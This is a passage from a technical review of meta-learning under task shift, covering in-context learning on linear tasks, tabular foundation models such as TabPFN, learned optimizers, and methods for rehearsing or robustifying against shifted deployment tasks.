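Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of training task $i$ on the context, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The second ideal learner is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimates towards zero. It is Bayes-optimal for the whole normal distribution, so it doesn't depend on which $M$ tasks the researchers drew.

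With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first learner, doing well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same tasks pushed it towards the first learner below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold was higher for larger transformers and lower with a stronger penalty on large weights. This suggests that a transformer with more room to memorise its tasks needs more of them before it learns a general method.

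Networks also switch between memorising and generalising on other problems. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on between 8 and 1,024 transition matrices, which are tables of how likely each symbol is to follow another. Throughout training, the networks' behaviour closely matched one of four simple predictors, two that memorise the training matrices and two that generalise.

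The experiments of Raventós and colleagues concern the part of the error that comes from training on too few tasks, as described in the previous section. The new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so there is no task shift.

### How much of the task space the training covers

Goddard and colleagues do test task shift. Each of their tasks is a vector of ten weights with length 1, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks fill a cap around a fixed axis. A 15° cap is a small patch, a 90° cap is half the sphere, and a 180° cap is all of it. They trained 12 networks, one for each cap from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each context contained 50 examples from a newly drawn task. They then measured the error on tasks at every angle from the axis.

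Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° learned specialised solutions, which did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the networks did about equally well in every direction. Surprisingly, performance on the far side of the sphere levelled off at about 120°, even though the nearest training task to the opposite pole was still 60° away.

The same kind of transition appeared in other settings:

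| Setting | Cap angle at the transition |
|---|---|
| Linear functions, no noise | about 120° |
| Linear functions, noise with variance 0.25 | about 135° |
| Linear functions with yes-or-no answers | about 135° |
| Small neural networks, all parameters on one sphere | about 60° |
| Small neural networks, each layer's parameters on its own sphere | about 135° |

The 60° result is the least clear-cut, because some regions of that sphere contain tasks that are much more alike than others.

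The networks did generalise to tasks unlike any in training, but at these thresholds they had already trained on nearly all the others. In ten dimensions, most directions are close to perpendicular to any given axis, so a 120° cap contains 94% of all directions, and a 135° cap contains more than 99%. The share of directions can't fully explain the threshold, though. In three dimensions a 120° cap contains only 75% of them, yet the threshold stayed near 120°. It also didn't move when the researchers used networks with two or three layers instead of ten.

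Some generalisation appeared well below the threshold. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more could also handle tasks with weight vectors shorter than 1, although every weight vector in training had a length of exactly 1.

To see how the two kinds of diversity interact, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks, varying the cap and using between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. They defined success as an error below 1% of the maximum possible. Networks trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap, and the researchers describe them as relying only on in-weights learning. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside the cap but failed outside it. Networks succeeded everywhere only when they were trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

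### Why an imperfect fit helps

The Bayes-optimal learner for a cap cannot learn a task outside it, because its prior gives every such task zero probability. At best, it settles on the task in the cap nearest to the true one. With a 120° cap and a true task 175° from the axis, the nearest task is 55° away, which gives an average squared error of 0.85. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

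The transformers did much better than this. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers succeed outside the cap precisely because they don't fit the training distribution as well as possible.

Training may leave this gap because closing it would improve predictions very little. Without noise, least squares is exact once it has ten examples, so information about the cap can improve only the first few of the 50 predictions in each sequence. If the cap excludes just 6% of directions, that improvement is small. Noise makes this information useful for longer, which would fit the higher threshold in the noisy experiments. This explanation is incomplete, because in three dimensions the cap excludes a quarter of all directions and the threshold hardly changes.

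By contrast, knowing about a narrow cap helps a lot. Least squares has an expected error of $1-k/10$ after $k$ noise-free examples, which is 0.9 after one and 0.5 after five. A learner that guesses the axis of a 15° cap has an error of at most 0.07 before it sees any examples. The specialised trained networks also beat least squares on tasks inside their caps when contexts were short, but with long contexts the 15° network did worse than least squares.

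A developer can't easily tell which kind of solution a network has learned. Both kinds do well on held-out tasks from the training distribution, and the specialised kind may score higher there. More training on the same tasks can also make a network worse at new kinds of task, as it did below the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. The only direct check is to test on tasks from outside the training distribution, which the developer has to think of first.

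### Tasks that need a different kind of function

Almost all of the new tasks so far had the same form as the training tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested whether a transformer can use its context to learn a form of function it wasn't trained on. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 coordinates, another on quadratic functions, which apply the weights to the squares of the coordinates, and a third on the outputs of small neural networks. They then tested each transformer on the other two kinds of task. With enough examples, each did about as well as an ordinary model of the kind it was trained on, fitted to the same examples. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on a quadratic task as a fitted linear model.

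The inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, so the squares of the coordinates are uncorrelated with the coordinates themselves. No linear function can therefore do better than always predicting zero, however long the context is. The transformer's error also spiked at exactly 20 examples. Linear models often have such a spike when there are as many examples as weights, so the transformer seems to have been fitting a linear function.

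Training on more tasks of the same kind didn't prepare transformers for new kinds. Even after training on up to a million linear functions, far more than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, they failed on quadratic functions and small neural networks. This result is compatible with the earlier paper, although Wang and colleagues present it as a refutation. A large sample of linear functions can be enough for a network to learn any linear function and still contain no information about quadratic ones.

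Training on several kinds of function gives a network more ways to fit a new one. On unfamiliar functions, such as square-root and cubic functions, a transformer trained on all three kinds did about as well as the best of the three transformers trained on a single kind. The best of those was always the one trained on small neural networks, which can approximate many other functions. Variety therefore helped with a new kind of function to the extent that one of the trained kinds could approximate it.

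Wang and colleagues analyse an ideal learner trained on several clusters of linear tasks, each with its own typical inputs. The learner favours clusters whose functions fit the examples in the context and whose typical inputs resemble those in the context. The proof about fit relies on restrictive assumptions, but simulations showed both preferences. The preference for clusters with similar inputs could create spurious correlations across tasks, much as the count of marked scans misled the learner in the invented hospital example.

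Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, had already found that transformers can choose well between the families of functions they were trained on but generalize poorly beyond them. When half of the training tasks used all 20 coordinates and the other half used only two, the transformer did about as well on each half as one trained only on that half. Another transformer, trained on straight lines and sine waves, could learn either from a few examples. Given the sum of a line and a sine wave, it made reasonable predictions when one dominated but erratic ones when both contributed substantially.

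The same researchers also tested how far a network can extrapolate within one family. Their sine waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on extreme ones. It had learned only the part of the sine-wave family that came up often enough in training, although a person may see the whole family as a single kind of task.

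A learner can also fail when only the inputs change. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) tested transformers on linear functions from the training distribution, but with different inputs. Training inputs had ten coordinates centred on 0, while test inputs had coordinates centred on 2 or 4. The transformers got moderately worse when the centre was 2 and failed to learn from the context when it was 4. Least squares would have worked in both cases, so the transformers had learned something that resembles least squares only for inputs like those in training.

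Goddard and colleagues suggest that more varied training inputs might fix this. When they restricted the inputs, rather than the tasks, to a cap, they again found a transition to a general solution, at about 105°, but it was much noisier.

### Language models and unfamiliar mappings

Language models often seem to learn new tasks from a few examples, but it is hard to know whether a task is new to them. Lampinen and colleagues note that models sometimes do a task accurately even when the examples in the prompt have random answers. In such cases the examples probably help the model identify a task it has already learned.

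A common way to make a task look new is to replace its labels, for example by using "foo" and "bar" for positive and negative reviews. Models can handle the new labels, but Wang and colleagues argue that this requires little new learning, because a model can find an example in the context that resembles the query and copy its label. In a synthetic version, they trained transformers to compute a linear function of the input, then look up in the context which label goes with the result. A transformer trained on enough different labels could handle labels it had never seen. When they replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, training on more labels no longer helped, even though the right label usually appeared in the context.

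They then gave the language model Llama-3-8B a task it was very unlikely to have seen before. They sorted words into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to 30 of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and gave each class an arbitrary word as its label. Llama's accuracy was close to 10%, which is chance. It did far better when the query word had already appeared in the context with its label, so that it only had to copy the label.

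This is good evidence that the model could not learn that particular rule, but weaker evidence about new tasks in general. A random rule on 30 out of 4,096 internal numbers has no connection to what the words mean, and a person could not find it either. As a control, the researchers trained a small transformer on a scaled-down version, which it learned well. That shows a model can learn this kind of task through training, but not that a model could easily work out the full version from a prompt.

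Newer models might do better. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, and it had to answer immediately in the test. A model that reasons at length before answering could propose rules and check them against the examples, a process these experiments did not measure. But a newer model may also score higher because it has trained on more tasks of this type. To tell whether a higher score came from broader training or a better ability to learn, researchers would have to know what the training data contained, or train models themselves with some kinds of task left out.

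### Which new tasks the theories cover

Two recent theories predict how well a learner will do on a new task from how that task relates to the training tasks. Both concern transformers that learn linear functions using a simplified attention mechanism, and both assume that the input distribution stays the same.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, cover new tasks that use the same input coordinates as the training tasks but give them different importance. A matrix $C_{\text{train}}$ records how strongly the training tasks vary in each direction, and $C_{\text{test}}$ does the same for the test tasks. The test error is the sum of a term that depends on the test tasks only through their overall size and a misalignment term:

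$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix that depends on the training tasks, their number, the context length and the noise. $\mathcal{K}$ is largest in the directions that were weakest in training, so test tasks that rely on those directions have the highest error.

A cruder measure uses the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ in place of $\mathcal{K}$. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the crude measure is 1. If their total variance is still 2 but is all in the first direction, the measure falls to 0.53, and if it is all in the second, the measure rises to 10. Test tasks can therefore be easier than the training tasks if they vary mainly in the directions that varied most in training.

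The theory also shows that error can rise with the number of training tasks if the test tasks rely on directions that were weak in training, probably because the network learns more firmly from a larger sample that those directions rarely matter. Training on the test distribution itself is also not always best. When there are few training tasks, it can be better to concentrate them on the most important directions than to learn every direction poorly. This advantage fades as the number of tasks increases.

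In a two-layer transformer with standard attention, ranking test distributions by the misalignment term gave almost the same order as ranking them by actual error (correlation 0.99). The crude measure reached 0.96, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a much simpler calculation, at least for tasks like these.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider new tasks that combine elements of different training tasks. Suppose half of the training tasks use only the first five coordinates and the other half use only the next five. No training task uses all ten, but a learner trained on both halves can handle tasks that use all ten. The researchers proved that with long enough contexts, the learner's error falls to the noise level on any task that combines the trained subspaces in this way.

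They also proved what happens when a task lies partly outside everything that the training tasks span. If those tasks span $q$ dimensions, and the new tasks lie at an angle $\theta$ from them, the error approaches

$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

The new tasks have a total variance of $q$, and a share $\sin^2\theta$ of it lies outside the span. The learner recovers the part inside and treats the rest as zero, so it misses a quarter of the variance at 30° and all of it at 90°. A small GPT-2-style transformer behaved in much the same way. The formula also fits the finding by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), which Goddard and colleagues cite, that transformers fail on tasks at right angles to those in training.

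Experiments by Kwon and colleagues extend this to some nonlinear functions. They trained a transformer on multiples of three fixed cosine waves, one wave at a time, and it could then learn sums of all three. Yadlowsky and colleagues had earlier found that a transformer failed on sums of a line and a sine wave. The results probably differ because the frequencies in the newer experiment never changed, so the transformer only had to find three multipliers, which is a linear problem. In the older experiment, the frequency varied from task to task, so the transformer also had to identify the wave with a line added to it.

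Neither theory explains the 120° threshold. Even a 15° cap contains directions that together span all ten dimensions, so the span condition holds for networks that fail outside their caps. Both theories also assume that the training tasks average to zero, while the tasks in a cap lean towards its axis. In the simplified network of Kwon and colleagues, reversing the sign of every answer in the context reverses the prediction, so if the network can learn a task, it can learn the opposite task equally well. But the real transformers trained on narrow caps did worst on roughly opposite tasks, so they must have learned to rely on the training tasks' lean towards the axis.

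### How the positive and negative results fit together

The results are consistent if training teaches a network a method for learning one family of tasks, or a few such methods and a way to choose between them. Varied training tasks make the method more likely to work for the whole family instead of only for those tasks, but they don't teach the network a method for another family. Least squares works as well for a direction on the far side of the sphere as for one near the axis, but it doesn't work for quadratic functions, even if the network has trained on a million linear ones.

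For example, a learner trained on enough of the invented hospitals might cope with a new one where the scanner's mark is a stronger or weaker sign than it was in any of them. It would probably fail at a hospital where the mark indicates disease in one ward and health in another, because no single meaning fits the whole hospital. Training on more hospitals of the original kind would not help, but adding a few where the mark's meaning depends on the ward might, since the learner could then discover that the meaning can vary within a hospital.

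The most useful variety is therefore in the ways that tasks differ, but it is hard to know how much of this variety a training set contains. For linear functions, the angle between two lists of weights naturally measures how similar the tasks are. Goddard and colleagues note that it is less clear how to measure similarity for more general problems. Without such a measure, a developer can count the tasks in a training set but can't tell how wide a range they cover, or whether the next customer's task falls within it.

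## How do learned learning methods fare on real problems?

A developer can run a learner on real tasks and compare it with ordinary methods, even without a measure of how far a customer's task lies from the training tasks. Researchers have made this comparison many times with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data.

### From synthetic tables to real ones

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, in which each arrow is a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. The program feeds random noise in at the top, applies the functions along the arrows, and records the values at a few points. One recorded value becomes the answer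 to predict and the others become the known columns. Each new draw of noise gives another row.

Each table is one task, with some rows as context and the rest as queries. A user later gives the transformer a real table in the same form, and the transformer fills in the missing answers by in-context learning.

TabPFN's designers widened the task distribution in advance by varying the size and difficulty of the tables and adding missing values, distorted scales and rounded numbers, so that TabPFN could learn to cope with untidy data. They then tested it on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, scaling the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 datasets that involved sorting rows into classes, TabPFN scored 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, a strong conventional method that combines many decision trees. After tuning, the scores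 were 0.952 and 0.822. These scores show how consistently TabPFN came near the top, but not how much lower its error was.

The move from synthetic to real tables didn't cancel the benefit of meta-learning, though it probably reduced it. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued TabPFN's training on real tables, and the resulting model did better than the original across 29 small datasets. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, shows a similar gain for a later version. The synthetic tables seem to have lacked something that real tables have in common.

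### Where conventional methods still win

In those first tests, the query rows were a random sample of each dataset. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, built a harder benchmark called BeyondArena. They chose 142 datasets, ranging from 100 rows to a million or more, and split each into context and query rows as its real use would require. In a grouped dataset, for example, the context rows might come from several hospitals and the query rows from others.

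One study compared three pretrained table models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods. The table models were significantly better on half of the datasets, tied with the best conventional method on another fifth, and clearly lost on 42 datasets. Of the dataset properties examined, only having more than 100,000 rows and being grouped predicted a poor rank for the table models. Datasets that required predicting later rows from earlier ones had looked difficult too, but 57% of them had more than 100,000 rows, and the effect was no longer significant after controlling for size.

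A learned prior should help less as data accumulate, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean, but that alone would lead to a tie with conventional methods. TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows but still fell far behind conventional methods on the large datasets, which suggests that it makes worse use of very long contexts than they do.

Grouped data are a clearer case of task shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of this type train on tables whose context and query rows come from the same process. A real table whose query rows come from a new hospital is therefore a new kind of task, even if all its columns look familiar. However, the measured loss may be somewhat too large, because the benchmark removes the column that identifies the group from some grouped datasets, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when the researchers left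 the data unchanged.

Prior Labs responded by widening the task distribution again. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), Prior Labs also trained the newest version on synthetic tables whose query rows come from a different group than the context rows. The model ranks first overall on a reduced version of BeyondArena. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods on grouped and time-ordered data, but tuned conventional neural networks still lead on both kinds of data when larger datasets are included. The most accurate variant, which uses extra computation for each prediction, beat the best conventional method on 79% of BeyondArena's test splits, compared with 96% on a more standard benchmark.

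It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the wider training tasks, because TabPFN-3.5 also has about four times as many parameters as TabPFN-3 and a new way of encoding each cell. The company's tests also gave the TabPFN models the group column that the original benchmark removes.

Rankings also don't show how much a model's own performance drops when the query rows differ from the context. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured this drop for nine table models on three datasets in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. The area under the ROC curve, the same ranking score used in the pneumonia study in the first section, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift. The drop was smallest when the models predicted voter turnout in the American South using data from other regions, and largest when they predicted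 high lead levels in children's blood across different levels of household poverty.

Models that did better on familiar rows also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones, as conventional models are known to do. Meta-learning on synthetic tables therefore seems to give no special protection against such shifts. The paper also compares training on real tables with training on synthetic ones, but that comparison is unreliable because it counts TabPFN among the models trained on real tables.

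The type of shift matters in other tests too. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), the tree-based method XGBoost was more accurate than an older version of TabPFN under both concept shift and covariate shift. Its lead was smaller under covariate shift, where the rule relating inputs to labels in the context still applies. In *CaDrift* (2026), TabPFN started well on simulated data streams but lost accuracy after the first shift, when its context could contain examples of both the old rule and the new one.

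### Training on tables that drift

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) had already tried to prepare TabPFN for rules that change over time. It kept TabPFN's random diagrams of causes and effects but let the strength of a few arrows vary with the date. A second random diagram computed those strengths from the date, so several of them could change together along curves that continued into the future. During training, the context covered earlier dates and the query rows came from later ones. The transformer trained on about 30 million such tables and learned to estimate a trend and extend it.

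Suppose the share of marked scans that show disease at one of the invented hospitals falls from 90% to 80% to 70% over three years. A learner trained on drifting tables could forecast about 60% for the fourth year, while an ordinary TabPFN would tend to predict something close to the old values. But if the share stays at 90% for three years and drops to 10% when the hospital swaps its scanners, the drop can't be predicted from the earlier scans, so training on gradual drift doesn't help.

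Helli and colleagues tested their model on eight synthetic datasets and ten real ones, in each case predicting later periods from earlier ones:

| Performance on later periods | Synthetic: best other method | Synthetic: drift-trained | Real: best other method | Real: drift-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
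| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains on real data are much smaller, and the gain in the area under the ROC curve is well within the margin of error. The model did become better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities came closer to how often it was right. Helli and colleagues say the gains are smaller because the synthetic datasets shifted more on average and because real shifts are more complicated and harder to extrapolate. They also acknowledge that real data may not fit their assumption that only a few causal relationships change. On real data from the same periods as the context, the drift-trained model's accuracy was 0.814, against 0.822 for the ordinary TabPFN, so any loss of accuracy in stable conditions was small.

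Nguyen and colleagues recently tested the drift-trained model on 14 datasets with other kinds of shift. Some of these shifts are unrelated to time, such as pictures in a new artistic style or birds against unusual backgrounds. On the shifted data, the model scored an average of 1.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary TabPFN, and 2.2 points lower on the datasets where the shift does serious harm. It did measurably worse on three datasets, and every harmful shift remained harmful. Widening the training distribution to include gradual change therefore did not make the model more robust to shifts in general.

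### Optimizers for larger networks and longer runs

An optimizer is the rule that turns each gradient into a change in a network's weights. Most developers use one that people designed, such as Adam. The outer loop for a learned optimizer runs many small training jobs, each of which counts as one task, and adjusts the rule so that it trains networks better. A gap between training and deployment is nearly unavoidable because people most want a better optimizer for jobs that are too expensive to run even a few times, so the outer loop has to use smaller and shorter ones.

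VeLO (2022) was an attempt to close this gap by training on thousands of varied tasks. The training took 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks but failed to generalise to networks with more than 600 million parameters.

Moudgil and colleagues went much further with far less. They trained their own optimizer, Celo2, for 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. It saw only four tasks, all of them to classify images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. The main difference is that Celo2 learns a smaller part of the job. VeLO chooses its own step sizes, but Celo2 leaves them to the user and learns only the pattern of each update:

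$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta_t\,\frac{u_t}{\mathrm{rms}(u_t)} - \eta_t\,\alpha\, p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is a block of weights at step $t$, $u_t$ is the change the learned rule proposes, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ sets an optional pull towards zero. The root mean square, $\mathrm{rms}(u_t)$, measures the typical size of the proposed change. If the rule proposes changes a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar network, dividing by it removes that error completely, so only the relative sizes of the changes within a block have to be right. In the full version, a fixed procedure borrowed from Muon, a recent human-designed optimizer, evens out the strength of each update across directions before this division.

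Celo2 stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in its meta-training, and did better than both VeLO and tuned Adam. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any meta-training run, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also roughly matched tuned Adam at training networks to play Atari games, where VeLO stalled at a much lower score.

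Part of this success came from adaptation outside the learned rule. The researchers tried seven step sizes on most deployment tasks and used a standard schedule to reduce the step size during each run. Celo2 was also competitive with Muon but not clearly better. Still, the experiment shows that a narrow training distribution can be enough when the designer knows which parts of the solution won't transfer and excludes them from what is learned.

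The length of the practice runs may matter as much as the size of the networks. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue that training on short runs often leaves learned optimizers unable to compete with conventional ones. Their method moves computation from redundant short runs to the longer runs where the optimizer fails, and adds guidance from an expert. It substantially improved performance on long runs and unfamiliar tasks, including training language models, and took less than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. This also widens the task distribution, but only in run length, which the designers already knew would differ in deployment.

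### Learning rules for new environments

Oh and colleagues discovered a rule for learning from rewards that also had to work outside its training tasks. They trained a population of agents, each in its own environment, with one shared network that defined what every agent should learn from its experience. The outer loop adjusted this network to improve the agents' performance. A new agent can then use the finished rule to learn from scratch in another environment, so the way of learning has to transfer but knowledge of how to play a particular game doesn't.

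The researchers discovered a first version of the rule on 57 Atari games and applied it unchanged to two unseen collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set, discovered a second version on the resulting 103 environments, and tested both versions on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. These environments differ radically from Atari in what an agent observes and can do. On several benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them.

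This is good evidence that a learned rule can be useful in quite different environments. But comparisons with existing methods don't show how much performance the rule loses in a new environment, because that would require comparing it with a rule discovered there. Oh and colleagues also report that performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments. Going from 57 to 103 environments changed all three at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

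### Similar tasks or varied tasks?

An experiment on earthquake detection comes closer to separating the effects of variety and similarity. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) built 243 tasks by simulating seismic signals under every combination of five settings with three values each, such as the shape of the source and the number of underground layers. In each task, a network must decide whether a five-second recording contains a signal or only noise. The noise is real and has five times the power of the signal.

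To create a task shift, the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree by similarity and held out one branch of 102 tasks for testing. They also built 35 test tasks from real earthquake recordings. They trained networks with Reptile and FOMAML, two simplified versions of MAML, and compared them with networks trained on the pooled data from all training tasks. Both kinds of network could then fine-tune on a few examples from each test task. A third kind trained from scratch on each test task.

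On the real earthquakes, the meta-learners matched or beat pooled training in nearly every setting. They adapted in fewer steps and were less prone to overfitting. Their advantage shrank as the network or the amount of data grew. Meta-learning and pooled training both beat training from scratch when there were few examples per training task and at least five examples of each class for fine-tuning.

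With more data per training task, however, meta-learning and pooled training both did worse on the real earthquakes than training from scratch. The researchers suggest that more training leaves a network "dug-in", so that it adapts easily to similar tasks but needs more data to learn very different ones. Another possible reason is that training from scratch is more competitive when data are plentiful. On the held-out simulated tasks, which were closer to the training tasks, the two methods usually still outperformed training from scratch.

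Myren and colleagues then changed how often each training task came up. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance, while "diverse" sampling gave each branch of the family tree equal weight, so the network trained less on groups of near-duplicates. Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the held-out simulated tasks but raised it on the real earthquakes, because it shifted training away from tasks that resembled the simulated test tasks and towards tasks that resembled the real recordings.

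The diverse sampling was the same in both cases, so diversity alone can't explain the opposite results. Similarity to the test tasks can explain them, which is consistent with the theory of task alignment in the previous section. The evidence is limited to two sets of test tasks and one way of increasing diversity, and the experiments varied how often tasks came up but not how many there were.

Similarity is also hard to measure well enough to guide the choice of training tasks. Myren and colleagues compared tasks by training a separate network on each and checking how alike the networks' internal representations were. The real earthquakes were moderately similar to the simulated tasks by this measure, but the networks adapted to the earthquakes more slowly than expected from the score. The measure also requires data from the deployment tasks, which a developer may not have when choosing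 what to train on.

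## Which methods help when deployment tasks differ, and what do they cost?

A developer who has no data from the deployment tasks can still prepare a learner for a shift. Training can include simulated shifts or concentrate on the hardest tasks. A system can also include several learners and choose between them after deployment, or return to ordinary learning when its learned method fails. All of these strategies assume something about future tasks. They also have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy on familiar tasks or a need for data from deployment.

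### Rehearsing shifts with unlabelled data

A new hospital has plenty of scans on its first day, but confirmed diagnoses may take weeks. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a model to adapt from unlabeled inputs alone. The handwriting example in the first section comes from this paper.

Each training step picks one domain, such as one writer, and draws a batch of $K$ examples from it. An adaptation rule $h$, which has parameters $\phi$ of its own, changes the model's weights $\theta$ after processing the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_K$ but not their labels. The adapted model $g$ then makes its predictions. Only now do the labels $y_k$ come in, to measure the error. Training adjusts both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce this error across the $S$ training domains:

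$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{z=1}^{S}\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta' = h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

After deployment, the model applies the same rule to a batch of new inputs. The simplest version changes only batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's activations. It uses averages from the current batch instead of the averages collected during training that an ordinary network uses. The network learns to work with single-batch averages during training, when every batch comes from a single domain.

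On the handwriting of 35 new writers, the best version raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 86.4%. A control version, whose training batches mixed different writers, reached only 81.6%, so most of the gain came from keeping writers separate in the training batches. However, the new writers came from the same population as the training writers, so this was not a task shift. A harder test used photographs with 22 kinds of corruption, mostly of different types from the 56 in training. The gains were smaller there, and just normalising with the test batch gave much of the improvement on the worst corruption.

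The results on more realistic datasets are mixed. This table shows average accuracy, with and without rehearsal:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Normalising on the test batch | The same, after rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, new writers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 70.4% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | 70.3% | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| Treatment classification (RxRx1) | 29.9% | 20.0% | 31.2% |
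| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 71.6% | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 53.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

Adapting to the test batch greatly improved performance on tumour images, but rehearsing the adaptation during training added nothing. On wildlife camera images, adapting hurt performance, and rehearsal recovered most of the loss. On satellite images, rehearsal made performance much worse.

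Ordinary training on pooled data is a strong baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found it competitive with the best specialised methods on every domain generalisation benchmark they surveyed. Zhang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks generally assume the same rule connects inputs to answers in every domain, which gives a model little reason to adapt. But in their own comparison, no method clearly beat ordinary training on the satellite images either. In the 2026 earthquake experiments described in the previous section, meta-learning's advantage over pooled training shrank as the networks or datasets grew. A developer should therefore include pooled training in any comparison.

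Rehearsal assumes that the new inputs reveal which rule applies. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees the best possible predictions only if a domain's inputs determine its labelling rule and new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. In the example of the invented hospitals, training rewards a model that has to adapt without diagnoses for inferring the mark's meaning from the share of marked scans. At the specialist chest hospital, that inference will be wrong, and the model will have no diagnoses to correct it. Rehearsing shifts can therefore encourage a model to rely on a spurious correlation across tasks.

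The method also needs training data sorted by domain and, after deployment, a batch of inputs from a single source. The inputs can arrive one at a time, and on another set of corrupted photographs, two versions of the method came close to their full accuracy within 50 images.

### Training for the hardest tasks

Ordinary meta-learning minimises the average error, so it can neglect a task that is rare or difficult. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, change the objective of MAML to

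$$\min_{w}\;\max_{i}\;F_i(w)$$

where $F_i(w)$ is the error on training task $i$ after the model has adapted from the starting weights $w$. Training alternates between two updates. One gives more weight to tasks with high errors, and the other improves the starting weights for the weighted tasks. The finished model has a guarantee for every mixture of the training tasks, because its error on a mixture cannot exceed its error on the worst ingredient, apart from a term for limited data. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside those mixtures.

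Tail-risk training is a compromise between training for the average task and training for the worst one. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level $\alpha$ is the average error over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of tasks. This is the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 0 and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ moves towards 1. In each training step, the learner adapts to a batch of tasks, ranks them by error and updates only on the worst ones. With five tasks and $\alpha = 0.4$, it updates on the worst three.

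Suppose that the training hospitals are of three equally common kinds, and that a developer can choose between three learners with these error rates:

| | Large urban | Small urban | Rural | Average | Worst two thirds | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 2% | 4% | 30% | **12%** | 17% | 30% |
| Learner B | 7% | 12% | 20% | 13% | **16%** | 20% |
| Learner C | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | **18%** |

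The average favours A, the tail objective with $\alpha = 1/3$ favours B, and the worst case favours C.

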